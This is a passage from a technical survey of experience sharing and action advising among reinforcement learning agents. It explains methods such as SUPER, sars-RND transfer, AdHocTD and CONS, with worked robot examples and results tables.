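The sending agent does all the selection. A setting called the bandwidth, β, sets the fraction of its transitions that an agent should send, and the researchers tried three rules for meeting it. The quantile rule compares a new transition's error with those of the last 1,500 transitions. If β is 0.1, the agent sends the transition when its error would rank among the 150 largest. The Gaussian rule saves memory by storing only the mean and spread of recent errors, and estimates the same cutoff from a bell curve. The stochastic rule selects transitions at random, giving those with larger errors a higher chance of being sent.

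The quantile rule generally did best, closely followed by the Gaussian rule, although the Gaussian rule never sent much less than 1% of transitions, even when set to send fewer. The stochastic rule did as well or worse, possibly because each transition gets only one chance to be sent, so an important one that isn't selected never reaches the other agents.

In Pursuit, eight agents chase 30 randomly moving targets on a grid, and surrounding a target takes at least two agents. In Battle, two teams of six fight each other. In Adversarial-Pursuit, eight prey lose points whenever one of four predators tags them. In the last two games, only one team learned and shared, and its opponents had fixed policies. The agents that didn't share used dueling DDQN, a refined form of DQN, and SUPER added the relay to the same learner.

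| Game | Training steps | No sharing | SUPER with the quantile rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 800,000 | 181.4 | 454.5 |
| Battle | 150,000 | −19.0 | 5.5 |
| Battle | 300,000 | 9.5 | 17.1 |
| Adversarial-Pursuit | 300,000 | −719.8 | −506.3 |

In Battle, the lead shrank from about 24 points to about 8 as training went on, so much of the benefit there was faster learning. SUPER also beat learning without sharing in three cooperative games and a two-player version of Space Invaders, and the advantage held over a range of learning rates and exploration settings.

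Gerstgrasser and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time. In one version, agents shared everything. In the other, they shared a small fraction chosen at random. Neither version did significantly better than no sharing in Pursuit and Battle. The results in Adversarial-Pursuit were less clear and depended on when they measured performance. They also varied the bandwidth in Pursuit from 0.0001 to 1. Performance peaked between 0.01 and 0.1, and agents that shared everything ended up performing slightly worse than agents that shared nothing.

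One reason may be how much of each agent's new data comes from its own experience. With eight agents and full sharing, each buffer receives seven outside records for every one of the agent's own, so the agent's own share is only 12.5%. That share rises to 59% at a bandwidth of 0.1 and 93% at 0.01. At least by this count, the best bandwidths in Pursuit leave each agent with more of its own data than the half that was enough for Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agents. Prioritized replay draws surprising records more often, so they make up a larger share of the actual training than of the buffer.

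This can't be the whole explanation, because agents that shared a small random fraction of their records also kept mostly their own data, and they gained no significant benefit from sharing. Limiting the number of shared records seems to have prevented harm, but the benefit seems to have come from selecting which ones to share.

### Why SEAC did badly in Pursuit

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran SEAC. After 800,000 steps in Pursuit, it performed well below even the agents that shared nothing, and it caught up only after about 8 million steps. The two papers compare SEAC with different baselines, so this does not necessarily contradict Christianos and colleagues' results.

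Christianos and colleagues compared SEAC with the same actor-critic learner without sharing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared it with DDQN and report no result for an actor-critic learner that worked alone. SEAC trains on each batch of experience once and discards it, whereas DDQN repeatedly reuses experience from its replay buffer. So sharing could help an actor-critic learner learn several times faster and still leave it far behind DDQN.

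The games also differ. Pursuit gives agents a small reward for getting next to a target, so they get some guidance long before their first capture. SEAC's largest gains came on tasks without such guidance. Poor tuning is another possible explanation, but a less convincing one, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues searched for better SEAC settings and ended up with the defaults.

Sharing everything helped SEAC's agents and not SUPER's, possibly because SEAC's agents use each other's records while they are fresh. Most of SEAC's importance weights lay between 0.5 and 1.5, so the agents were acting much alike and each was learning from behavior close to its own. In Pursuit, a SUPER agent's replay buffer held up to 120,000 transitions, many of them from policies that partners had since abandoned, and DQN does not weight transitions by how likely the receiver would be to take the same actions.

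In SEAC's appendix, sharing improved DQN on one of two tasks. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite the appendix as finding no improvement, and attribute this to the lack of selection. Their own experiment with SUPER is better evidence for selection, because only the choice of records changed while the learner and the game stayed the same.

### What a large TD error can mean

SUPER measures how much a transition surprised the sender, but the transition's usefulness depends on how much the receiver would learn from it. Suppose robot A has valued the service lift at 8 and now finds that it is worth 2. The error is −6, so A sends the record, although B already knows that the lift is slow. A also knows that the covered walkway is worth 9, so its trips there no longer produce any error and it never sends those records. But B values the walkway at 3 and would learn a lot from them.

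Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge that the sender's error is only a proxy for what the receiver needs. They consider the proxy justified when the agents are similar, but don't expect it to work when they are very different. Agents that start together and learn at the same pace will often be surprised by the same things. The proxy should get worse as one agent becomes more skilled than the other, which is also when the less skilled agent has the most to learn from the other.

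SUPER also requires every agent to have the same observations and actions, and each action to have the same effect for every agent. Even the two players in Space Invaders did not meet this requirement at first, because each had a fixed color. The researchers added a colored bar to the screen to show which player an agent controlled, and shuffled the players between episodes.

Another weakness is that large errors can come from randomness that no agent can learn to predict. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. An agent that has correctly learned the expected reward of 5 still gets an error of 5 or −5 on every try. A second action always gives 3, and the agent values it at 2. The error is only 1, but this record contains something to learn. A filter that selects large errors sends records of the first action instead. Under the quantile rule, this problem gets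 worse as the sender improves, because the rule always sends the few percent of records with the largest errors, and a well-trained agent's largest errors are mostly ones that training can't remove.

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes the same problem in a single agent's replay buffer and proposes ranking transitions by epistemic uncertainty, the part of an agent's uncertainty that more learning would reduce. This worked better than the comparison methods on Atari games. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) tries a variant that ranks by the expected TD error, estimated over many visits, instead of the error from a single visit. In the example, the gamble's errors average out to zero, while the undervalued action keeps its error of 1. A sender could compute both scores, though neither was designed for choosing records for another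 agent.

False rewards are more dangerous than noisy ones. Suppose a receiver and seven partners have each tried an action 1,000 times. It really pays 1 on average, with modest variation, and everyone values it correctly. The receiver's sensor works, but the partners all have a fault that records −10 instead of the true reward in 1% of tries. Each partner therefore has ten false records with an error of −11, far larger than any honest error. This is what the receiver ends up with, if honest surprises are as often good as bad:

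| What each partner sends | Records received | False records | Average reward in the receiver's buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7,000 | 70 | 0.90 |
| A random 10% | 700 | 7 | 0.95 |
| The 10% with the largest errors | 700 | 70 | 0.55 |
| The 1% with the largest errors | 70 | 70 | 0.28 |

In the last case, the receiver has 1,000 honest records that average 1 and 70 false ones of −10, so the overall average is (1,000 − 700) / 1,070, or 0.28. If another action reliably yields 0.5, the receiver now prefers it, even though it is worse. The strictest filter does the most damage, because it lets every false record through and removes the honest ones that would have diluted them. Prioritized replay would add to the damage by drawing the false records more often.

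This case is extreme because all seven partners have the same fault. With only one faulty partner, the average stays at about 0.9 under either strict filter. But using the receiver's TD error instead of the sender's would not help, because the receiver also values the action at 1 and so the false record produces just as large an error.

### Comparing what two agents are sure of

In 2023, Castagna and his supervisor Ivana Dusparic instead proposed Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning, which selects records that are familiar to the sender and unfamiliar to the receiver. No agent is the permanent teacher, and the agents exchange records only once every few hundred episodes.

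The method needs a way to measure familiarity when counting doesn't work. Random network distillation does this by giving the same input to two neural networks. The first has random parameters that never change. The second is trained to reproduce the first one's output, and it becomes accurate only for inputs similar to those it has trained on. A larger error therefore indicates a less familiar input.

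The usual version uses only the state. A soccer player may have stood in front of the goal a hundred times without ever shooting, and the usual version would treat anything the player did there as familiar. The new version, sars-RND, uses the whole transition, which consists of the state, action, reward and next state. In a test, an agent repeated one action for 250 steps and then switched to another. At the switch, sars-RND jumped while the usual measure stayed flat. When the agent returned to the first action, sars-RND rose again, but less.

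Each agent stores its transitions along with its uncertainty about each one at the time. When a transfer is due, the agent with the lowest average uncertainty becomes the source or, under an alternative rule, the agent with the best recent scores. Every other agent calculates its own uncertainty about the source's transitions and subtracts the source's stored uncertainty. The difference is 0.6 if the receiver's uncertainty is 0.7 and the source's was 0.1, and 0 if both are 0.7. The receiver trains on the transitions with the largest differences, up to a fixed number.

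Two other selection rules served as comparisons. One picked at random among transitions with an above-median difference. The other put the difference and the receiver's own TD error on the same scale and added them, which is close to what Gerstgrasser and colleagues later suggested for SUPER. In a predator-prey game, the plain difference usually did best, followed by the mixed score and then random picking. The mixed score did best when batches were largest and the source was chosen by uncertainty. The gaps were small, and no rule clearly won in Cart-Pole, so adding the receiver's error to confidence has not yet shown much benefit.

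Castagna's thesis reports results in four environments:

| Environment | Agents that share | Result compared with no sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Five, each with its own cart | Small gain, from about episode 1,400 of 1,800 |
| Predator-prey with two competing teams | Four in one team | Modest gain in reward, captures and wins |
| Half Field Offense, a simplified soccer game | Three attackers against two defenders | Up to 2.5 times as many goals |
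| Ride-sharing with 200 simulated taxis in Manhattan | Four, each in charge of one zone | Slightly fewer requests served, more driving without passengers |

The soccer result stands out because sharing relatively few transitions had a large effect. Each attacker received 100 transitions every 400 episodes, or about 4,500 over all of training, and over the last 5,000 episodes the team was on average twice as likely to score as attackers who did not share. The result is based on ten runs. Attackers who could ask trained experts what to do scored far more from early on, but their performance then leveled off, and the sharing team had nearly caught up by the end.

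Sharing more data did not reliably help. In Cart-Pole the agents did best with 5,000 transitions per transfer, the largest amount tested. In the predator-prey game they generally did best with 500, the smallest. Castagna suggests that predators spend much of their time surrounded by empty cells, where no action changes what they see, and that large batches contain many such moments. Choosing the source by low average uncertainty may worsen the problem, since an agent that has mostly seen empty cells will be very certain about them. In an earlier experiment, a new predator trained on the records of a fully trained agent before it started. With 5,000 records it beat a predator without help under every selection threshold. With 10,000 the benefit shrank, and under some thresholds the new predator did no better, or did worse, than one without help.

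Sharing experiences slightly hurt performance in the taxi experiment, where the agents' situations differed. The four zones did not overlap, so a policy for one zone received records from streets where it would never have to make a decision. Two advice-based methods also did slightly worse than no sharing, but the selection rule probably contributed to the loss. It gives the highest scores to the transitions about which the receiver is most uncertain, and these include ones the receiver will never need.

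Sharing worked better when the agents worked in the same area at different times of day, with two learning from morning requests and two from evening requests. In the evening test, the agents trained on evening requests served more passengers with sharing than without, and drove no further in total. They seem to have learned something about the same streets from morning trips that they had not learned from evening trips. But one agent was the source in most of the transfers, and Castagna concludes that sars-RND is not suited to choosing the source when conditions differ. When all four agents trained on morning requests and were tested on evening ones, sharing slightly reduced the number of requests served.

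### Telling a useful record from a misleading one

Confidence and TD error detect different things, as the table of typical records from robot A shows. The table assumes that both robots' estimates are accurate wherever they have had plenty of honest experience. The last column uses A's uncertainty when it made each record.

| Robot A's record | A's TD error | B's TD error | B's uncertainty minus A's |
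|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut that A has just found | Large | Large | Near zero |
| A shortcut that A has used for weeks, unknown to B | Small | Large | Large |
| A route that both know well | Small | Small | Near zero |
| A lift with random waiting times that both know well | Large | Large | Near zero |
| A false reading that happened once | Large | Large | Near zero |
| A false reading that A's sensor gives every day | Small | Large | Large |
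| A true record from a wing that B never enters | Small | Usually large | Large |

SUPER would share the new shortcut but also the one-off false reading. Castagna's method would share neither, because A was unsure of both when it recorded them. It would share the old shortcut, which SUPER would leave out, but also the daily false reading, because A is used to that reading and B is not.

Combining the scores does not solve this. The new shortcut and the one-off false reading have the same entries in every column. The old shortcut, the daily false reading and the record from the other wing also match one another in every column. B would need some other kind of information to tell them apart.

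Knowing where B works would be enough to assess the record from the other wing. *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management* (2025) describes a similar filter for mobile-phone networks. A base station sends its records only to stations with which its signal interferes strongly enough, because those stations face the same problem. This takes much less computation than comparing uncertainties, but it requires a known physical link between one agent's situation and another's.

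To catch false readings, B could check what happens after it uses A's information. In *XferAgent* (2026), language-model agents score a shared experience by how well their own tasks went when it was in the prompt. They rely on other agents' results until they have enough of their own. A false lesson should eventually drop out of the prompt, but only after the receiver has acted on it a few times, and a task can also go badly for reasons unrelated to the lesson.

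## When should an agent follow another agent's advice?

In action advising, one agent tells another which action to take in its current state. They need only a common list of actions, so even a program and a person can advise each other.

Most work on the subject builds on a teacher-student framework that Torrey and Taylor proposed in 2013. A teacher watches the student and may suggest an action at any step, until it has used up a fixed number of suggestions called the budget. The budget stands for the cost of communication or a human teacher's limited attention. In early advising, the teacher spends it on every step from the start of training. In importance advising, it speaks only where the choice matters, which it measures by the gap between its own highest and lowest Q-values:

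I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

At the junction where the corridor is worth 8 and the detour 5, the gap in value is 3. In a hallway where both directions are worth about 6, the gap is near 0 and the teacher saves its advice. In mistake correcting, the student announces the action it intends to take, and the teacher speaks only if it disagrees. Castagna describes a variant in which the teacher predicts the student's action, so the student does not have to announce it.

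Da Silva, Glatt and Costa write in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that this framework assumes a teacher with a fixed, good policy and a student that follows the teacher's advice blindly. These assumptions made the problem manageable. A novice has little basis for rejecting advice, and only when a teacher's Q-values are accurate does the gap between them show which states matter. But following advice blindly can hurt a student even when the teacher is an expert.

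### A good player can be a poor teacher

Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) point out in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a teacher's Q-values are valid only for an agent that continues with the teacher's policy. The teacher's best action is therefore best for the student only if the student keeps acting as the teacher would. When advice is limited, the student usually returns to its own policy after one step. That policy differs most from the teacher's early in training, when the student most needs advice.

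Suppose robot A values a route through the loading dock at 9, because it knows the turns that follow, and the main corridor at 7. It tells robot B to head for the dock, then uses up its advice budget and can't guide B any further. If B misses a later turn, the trip is worth only 2. If B has probability p of getting the remaining turns right, the dock route's expected value is 9p + 2(1 − p), which exceeds the corridor's 7 only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Below that, A's advice is bad for B, even though A correctly reported its own best action.

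Fachantidis and colleagues tested teachers in Pac-Man, a maze game where the player collects points while four ghosts chase it. They trained six teachers that differed mainly in how much they discounted later rewards, and let each play 500 games alone. Each teacher then advised new students on every fourth step, up to 1,000 times. The best player averaged 3,634 points but was not the best teacher. The two most helpful teachers averaged only 2,608 and 2,493 points, and the latter was the worst player of the six.

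Those two were the most consistent players. Their scores had a standard deviation of 28% of the mean, compared with 33% for the best player and 44% to 48% for the rest. A steady policy may avoid positions where one wrong move is fatal, which would help a student that is likely to make mistakes. In a further test of 30 teachers that differed only in their training experience, the correlation between this percentage and the student's score was −0.3, so consistency is a weak guide. Matching the teacher to the student did not guarantee success either. One student did significantly worse than it would have alone, although its teacher discounted later rewards exactly as it did.

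Fachantidis and colleagues conclude that the ideal teacher would be the student itself after it has finished learning. If a student's sensors cannot tell two situations apart, it cannot follow a policy on its own that treats them differently, even if that policy works well for the teacher. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) reports an experiment that may show this effect. An agent was trained to control a simulated walking robot from incomplete observations, with advice from a network that had learned the original version of the task. The agent reached about 2,500 points per episode with advice but about 1,400 alone. A student's score with advice can therefore greatly overstate what it has learned.

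### Too much expert advice

In *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) gave students more advice than they could use. In one task, a student had 50 steps to cross a small grid with pits, and its teacher always knew the shortest path. The student trained for 100,000 steps. With a budget of 5,000 suggestions, most ways of distributing the advice worked well. With 50,000, performance collapsed, most severely under early advising, where the student followed the teacher's advice for the whole first half of its training.

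The advice was optimal in both cases. But a student that always follows advice rarely sees what happens after a mistake, so it has much the same problem as Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agents. Ilhan and colleagues also attribute the collapse to students not acting on their own policies often enough.

They repeated the comparison on five simplified Atari games, with budgets of 50,000 and 250,000 suggestions over 1.5 million steps. The table gives the area under the learning curve, in thousands, for early advising. The area is larger when a student learns faster or performs better by the end.

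| Game | No advice | 50,000 suggestions | 250,000 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 11.0 | 24.2 | 18.5 |
| Breakout | 44.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Freeway | 5.2 | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| Seaquest | 4.3 | 24.8 | 18.0 |
| Space Invaders | 125.1 | 148.6 | 124.1 |

The larger budget gave worse results in every game, but it eliminated the benefit of advice only in Space Invaders. Most of the harm was slower learning, since final scores fell much less and even rose in Breakout.

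Spreading the advice out helped in some tasks. In Breakout, students that asked for advice at random on half of their steps did better with the larger budget than with the smaller one. On the grid, however, asking at random with the small budget was no better than getting no advice, because the student never followed the teacher long enough to reach the goal. It seems that a student needs to follow advice for long enough at a time to see a route, and to make enough of its own attempts in between.

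A student can also decide when to ask, for example when its state is unfamiliar or its values are uncertain. This fails if the teacher arrives late. When Ilhan and colleagues introduced the teacher a quarter of the way through training on the grid, students using these rules had already settled on poor policies and failed to learn from the teacher. The researchers' own method measures novelty by random network distillation, but trains the predictor network only on states in which the student has received advice. A state therefore stays novel until the student has received advice there, so these students still asked and learned.

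### Learners that advise each other

Da Silva and colleagues dropped the expert altogether. In their 2017 method, AdHocTD, all agents start as novices and advise each other while they learn. Each one counts its visits n to every state, and asks for advice in state s with probability

P(ask) = (1 + v)^(−√n)

An agent that hears the request answers with probability

P(advise) = 1 − (1 + u)^(−√n × I(s))

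where n and I(s) are now the adviser's own visit count and Q-value gap. The constants v and u set how quickly the probabilities change, and the experiments used 0.5 and 1.5. An agent always asks in a state it has never visited. After 4 visits it asks 44% of the time, after 25 visits 13%, and after 100 visits 2%. An adviser with 25 visits and a gap of 0.2 answers 60% of the time, and one with 100 visits and the same gap 84%. If its gap is only 0.02, 100 visits give it a 17% chance of answering. Separate budgets limit how often an agent can receive and give advice. If several advisers answer, the student takes the action that most of them recommend.

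In a test with three soccer attackers facing a skilled goalkeeper, attackers using AdHocTD scored in significantly more episodes than attackers without advice. Over 50 runs, this advantage lasted from about episode 1,400 until training ended at episode 5,000, and the attackers used less than 40% of their advice budget. Importance advising between novices did worse than no advice from about episode 100 to 750 and brought no benefit later. A novice's Q-values can differ widely just because of the order in which it happened to try actions, so a large gap between them is not a sign of knowledge. Adding mistake correcting made importance advising worse in the long run, because the budget lasted longer and the students received more misleading advice.

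AdHocTD avoids some of this by counting how often an agent has visited a state. But the count measures how familiar the agent is with the state, not how well it acts there, and da Silva and colleagues themselves call it a very coarse estimate of a policy's quality.

### How a team spreads a mediocre habit

Ba, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a game in which it matters whether agents follow each other's advice. Six miners can pick up stones worth 0.3 each, one per step. They can also mine gold, which takes ten steps. A miner loses 1 on each of those steps and receives 30 at the end. Gold averages 2 per step, nearly seven times as much as stones, but a miner that gives up after nine steps has lost 9. Most miners learn to collect stones first.

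Suppose five miners have this habit and the sixth discovers gold. When one of the five asks for advice, at most one answer can favor gold, and the majority vote discards it. When the sixth asks, it may hear five recommendations for stones. Each miner that follows the majority gets a reward of 0.3, records another visit and becomes more likely to recommend stones. No miner has made a false report, and every adviser knows the place well. The votes are also not independent, because some advisers learned the habit from each other.

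The miners are less trapped than the robots in an informational cascade, because they ask for advice less often as their visits add up and they keep exploring. Ba and colleagues still found that AdHocTD spread the experienced agents' preference for a suboptimal behavior through the whole team.

### Sharing failures and keeping a choice

Ba and colleagues' own method, Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing (CONS), has teachers share what to avoid as well as what to do. The student uses the answers to adjust its action probabilities, and then still makes its own choice. It works as follows:

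1. The student asks with the same probability as in AdHocTD. It sends its observation, how often it has seen it, and its highest Q-value there.
2. Another agent answers only if it has seen the observation more often or has a higher maximum Q-value for it.
3. The answer contains the teacher's best and worst actions, the probability with which it would take each, and a score called prestige.
4. The student moves its own probabilities for those actions part of the way toward the teachers'.
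5. It picks an action by a rule called targeted exploration, which rules out the least promising actions.

All probabilities come from Q-values through the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e^Q. A teacher's confidence is

Γ = |A| σ / √(|A| − 1)

where |A| is the number of actions and σ the standard deviation of their probabilities. Γ is 0 when all actions are equally likely and 1 when the teacher is certain of one. Prestige is √n × Γ, so it is high for a teacher that has seen the situation often and has a clear preference. The student weights the teachers in proportion to e raised to their prestige, and the weights add up to 1.

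If p is the student's probability for an action that teachers call best, and p′ is a teacher's probability for it, the new value is

p + (1 − g) × τ × Σ weight × (p′ − p)

where the sum includes only teachers with p′ above p. For an action that teachers call worst, g replaces 1 − g and the sum includes only teachers with p′ below p. The constant τ, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the step.

The number g is the weight of negative knowledge, and it falls as training goes on:

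g = 1 / ((1 − a) x / x₀ + a)

x is the current episode, x₀ is the episode in which sharing begins (5,000 in the experiments), and a adjusts how fast g changes. With a = 0, as in the mining game, g is 1 at episode 5,000, 0.5 at episode 10,000 and 0.1 at episode 50,000. The reasoning is that agents in a hard task at first know far more about failure than about success.

### One update in numbers

Robot B is at a junction it has seen twice, and asks robots A and C for advice.

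| Robot | Corridor | Detour | Lift | Visits | Confidence | Prestige | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (student) | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 2 | | | |
| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.56 | 1.67 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.26 | 1.32 | 0.41 |

Both teachers call the detour best and the corridor worst. C has been there more often, but A's clearer preference gives it more weight. Suppose it is episode 6,250, so g is 0.8, and τ is 0.5. B's probabilities become

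Corridor: 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.5 × [0.59 × (0.10 − 0.36) + 0.41 × (0.20 − 0.36)] = 0.27

Detour: 0.34 + 0.2 × 0.5 × [0.59 × (0.70 − 0.34) + 0.41 × (0.50 − 0.34)] = 0.37

The lift stays at 0.30. The three values no longer add up to 1, so B applies softmax again, which gives 0.32 for the corridor, 0.35 for the detour and 0.33 for the lift. B's confidence is now only 0.03.

In targeted exploration, B takes its top action with a probability equal to its confidence. Otherwise, it removes one or more of the least likely actions and draws from the rest. The higher its confidence, the more actions it removes. Here it removes only the corridor, and B takes the detour 53% of the time and the lift 47%. An obedient student would always take the detour and never find out whether the lift was better.

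The example also shows a weakness. If B had initially favoured the corridor more, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the same advice would have lowered the corridor's probability only to 0.33. The lift would still have had the lowest probability, so B would have kept the corridor and ruled out the lift, even though neither teacher had warned against it.

The second softmax also evens out the probabilities so much that B's confidence stays low. With five actions, as in the mining game, the published formulas keep it below about 0.26 even if every teacher is certain. A student that has just taken advice therefore explores most of the time, which may partly explain why CONS does well in games that reward exploration.

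### What the tests of CONS found

In the mining game with six miners, CONS needed about half as many episodes as AdHocTD to reach the same performance, and then surpassed it. Its lead was larger in a harder version with three miners, where mining took 8 of an episode's 25 steps. A method that shared recorded experience did badly because it had few records of successful mining and many of stone collecting.

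In the second task, four agents search for a treasure worth 15 in one of six red boxes. Opening a red box costs 2 and requires two agents at once. Yellow boxes cost 1 to open and always contain a coin worth 2. Opening a single red box therefore gains 0.5 on average and opening a yellow one gains 1, but a team that keeps opening red boxes until it finds the treasure gains about 8 on average. CONS learned faster and earned more than the other methods.

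In the third task, Cleanup, which has no such trap, apples grow only while an agent keeps a river clean, so the four agents must divide the work. Under AdHocTD, performance dropped sharply midway through training as agents switched back and forth between cleaning the river and collecting apples, and Ba and colleagues think advice made the switching worse. CONS learned slightly more slowly than the best competing method at first but finished ahead of it.

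CONS agents used 30.1% as much of their asking budget as AdHocTD agents in the six-miner game, 33.5% as much with three miners and 8% as much in Cleanup. Ba and colleagues attribute this to the rule that lets only better-informed agents answer. However, CONS deducts from the budget only when an answer changes one of the student's probabilities, whereas AdHocTD deducts for any advice received. The CONS figures therefore leave out answers that changed nothing, so the reduction in messages may be smaller.

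Ba and colleagues also removed parts of CONS in the six-miner game. Students that received only warnings did better than students that received only recommendations, and students that received both did best. Without targeted exploration, CONS learned about as slowly as AdHocTD at first but performed much better by the end. The soft update therefore seems to protect against bad habits, while targeted exploration speeds up early learning. This evidence comes from one game, which the researchers designed so that failure would be common, and warnings may be less useful where most actions are harmless. The main comparisons also used only three to five runs per task.

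### When CONS is the wrong choice

Each teacher calculates its own prestige, and the student cannot check it. A dishonest agent could claim a high number, but an honest one can mislead too. For example, a miner that has collected stones a thousand times is both experienced and certain. The exponential weights then magnify small differences in prestige. If two teachers both have a confidence of 0.6, one after 100 visits and the other after 25, their prestige scores are 6 and 3, and the more experienced one gets 95% of the weight. CONS assumes that teachers mean well, and it protects against their mistakes mainly by limiting how far their advice can move the student.

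The method needs a countable set of observations and a fixed list of actions, so it does not suit a robot arm that can move by any angle. It also assumes that all agents receive observations in the same form and that the same behavior earns rewards for all of them. In Cleanup, Ba and colleagues had to give every agent the same color at the center of its own view before observations could be matched between agents.

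Ba and colleagues say that strict obedience is better than targeted exploration when the best strategy is obvious or there is no mediocre alternative to get stuck on, because exploration then only wastes time. An agent that doesn't yet know the task may find it hard to tell whether either condition holds.

### What several imperfect teachers can guarantee

Zhan and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee for students with imperfect teachers. Their student asks every teacher for an action in each state, stores the majority's choice and treats the result as a single "grand teacher", which it follows less and less over time. To derive the factor 1 − β + ρβ for the student's regret, they assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the teachers' policies are fixed, and that the student can get from any state to any other, apart from states it may leave for good. The student must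 also use REGAL.C, a learning method that estimates how the environment works and plans with an optimistic version of those estimates. Every teacher must have enough budget to give advice once in every state, which is far more than most work on advising allows.

In the theorem, β is the teacher's lowest weight at any stage. The experiments halved the weight ten times, to about 0.001, so under the theorem a perfect teacher lowers the limit on regret by only 0.1%. Students with perfect teachers had no regret in those experiments, so the theorem greatly understates how much good advice can help. For a bad teacher, β should be the highest weight, which was 0.5 in the experiments, because the harm is greatest while the student still listens. The proof's steps also require the highest weight in this case.

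The theorem also does not show that voting helps, since it treats the grand teacher as one policy. Voting helps if teachers are right more often than wrong and make different mistakes. With two possible actions and three independent teachers, the majority is right 65% of the time if each teacher is right 60% of the time, but only 35% if each is right 40% of the time. If all three learned from the same source, the vote adds nothing.

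Zhan and colleagues also derive a condition for negative transfer. Once common terms cancel, the condition is that the teacher's policy earns less reward in the student's task than the student's policy does. This is correct, but a student would have to try out the teacher's policy to check it, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this usually takes a lot of resources.

### Reusing and rejecting advice

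A student that can ask a teacher for advice only a limited number of times can reuse the advice it has already received. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021) trained a separate network to imitate the teacher's past advice. The student follows this network in similar states, but only where the network's uncertainty is low. It measures uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and checking how much the outputs vary. This significantly improved learning in three Atari games. But the check measures only how reliably the network predicts the teacher's advice, so the student will also repeat mistakes the teacher makes consistently.

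*Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sahir, İlhan and colleagues, 2022) describes a student that asks its teacher for advice when it is uncertain about its own value estimates, and reuses old advice when its model of the teacher is certain. To the researchers' surprise, this did not beat earlier methods of reuse, though using a separate measure for each decision seems more sensible than using one for both.

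Advice can also be too general to reuse safely. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" made learning significantly worse in a simple game. Advice that the learning agent requested when it was unsure improved learning in a block-stacking task. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) describes a less strict way to use general advice. A person says how good or bad a situation is likely to be, which makes the actions that lead there more or less likely without forbidding any of them.

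A student with several advisers can learn from its results which advisers to ignore. Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023) present algorithms for this in *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the algorithms converge and derive bounds on how much experience is needed. In three test environments, their agents combined the expertise of different advisers and learned to ignore bad advice.

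The accuracy an agent needs from advice depends on how much harm wrong advice does. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, trained students on a grid where the goal moved every ten episodes. The students always followed available advice, and wrong advice was always the worst possible action. Students without teachers averaged −15.8 points. Those with advice that was available 60% of the time and correct 60% of the time averaged 0.5, and those with constant, perfect advice averaged 9.2. When either availability or accuracy was below 60%, advice was no better than none. The study tested only levels 20 percentage points apart, so the accuracy threshold could be anywhere between 40% and 60%. It would probably be lower if wrong advice were random instead of the worst possible action.

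In a second experiment, the goal stayed in one place and the student chose among five teachers by the total reward it had collected with each. It chose one teacher 93% of the time, the one with the smallest reward for reaching the goal. Mesto and Cruz see this as a preference for caution, because small penalties add up to a better total during early failures. But another teacher had both smaller penalties and a larger reward for the goal, and the student hardly ever chose it, so caution can't be the whole explanation. The scoring rule may matter more, because if rewards are mostly positive, a teacher that gets ahead early is chosen more often and its total keeps growing, even if another teacher would have been better. A student that compared average reward per consultation, and occasionally tried the other teachers, would be less likely to favor a teacher just because it got ahead early.

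## How can an agent allow for outdated knowledge and different goals?

An honest and capable sender can still pass on information that is wrong for the receiver. The corridor may have changed since the sender drove through it, the sender may be heading for another ward, or the sender may be able to open a door that the receiver can't. The receiver can check the information's age and the sender's goal fairly easily if messages include them, but it will have more trouble finding out whether it could do what the sender did.

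### Peers, advisors and old records

Du and colleagues built checks for age and goals into a method they call Share-Reason-Aggregate. Their agents move around a grid toward goals of their own while obstacles appear and disappear. Each agent keeps a map that holds, for every cell, a label such as "clear" or "obstacle" and the time since the agent was last there. When agents come within sight of each other, they go through three phases:

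1. Share. The receiver announces its goal. An agent with the same goal counts as a peer and sends its map records and the parameters of its actor and critic networks. An agent with another goal counts as an advisor if it knows something relevant. It works out the shortest path from the receiver's position to the receiver's goal, and sends only its records of the cells on that path.
2. Reason. For each cell, the receiver keeps the most recent record. It also measures how far its map, as it was before the exchange, overlaps with each peer's map.
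3. Aggregate. The receiver averages its parameters with those of peers whose maps overlap with its own by at most 0.5.

The measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity:

J = (records found in both maps) / (different records in the two maps together)

Two records count as the same only if both the cell and the label match. In the averaging step, the receiver's new parameters are 0.9 times its current parameters plus 0.1 times the average of the selected peers' parameters.

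### One exchange on a small grid

Robot B is at cell (1,1) of a three-by-three grid, and its goal is (3,3). It meets robot A, which has the same goal, and robot C, which has a different goal. The numbers in brackets show how many steps old each record is. None of the robots has information about cell (1,3).

| Cell | B's map | Peer A's map | Advisor C's path | B's map afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
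| (1,1) | Clear (0) | | Clear (62) | Clear (0) |
| (1,2) | Clear (2) | Clear (50) | | Clear (2) |
| (2,1) | Clear (1) | | Clear (61) | Clear (1) |
| (2,2) | Clear (40) | Blocked (5) | Clear (60) | Blocked (5) |
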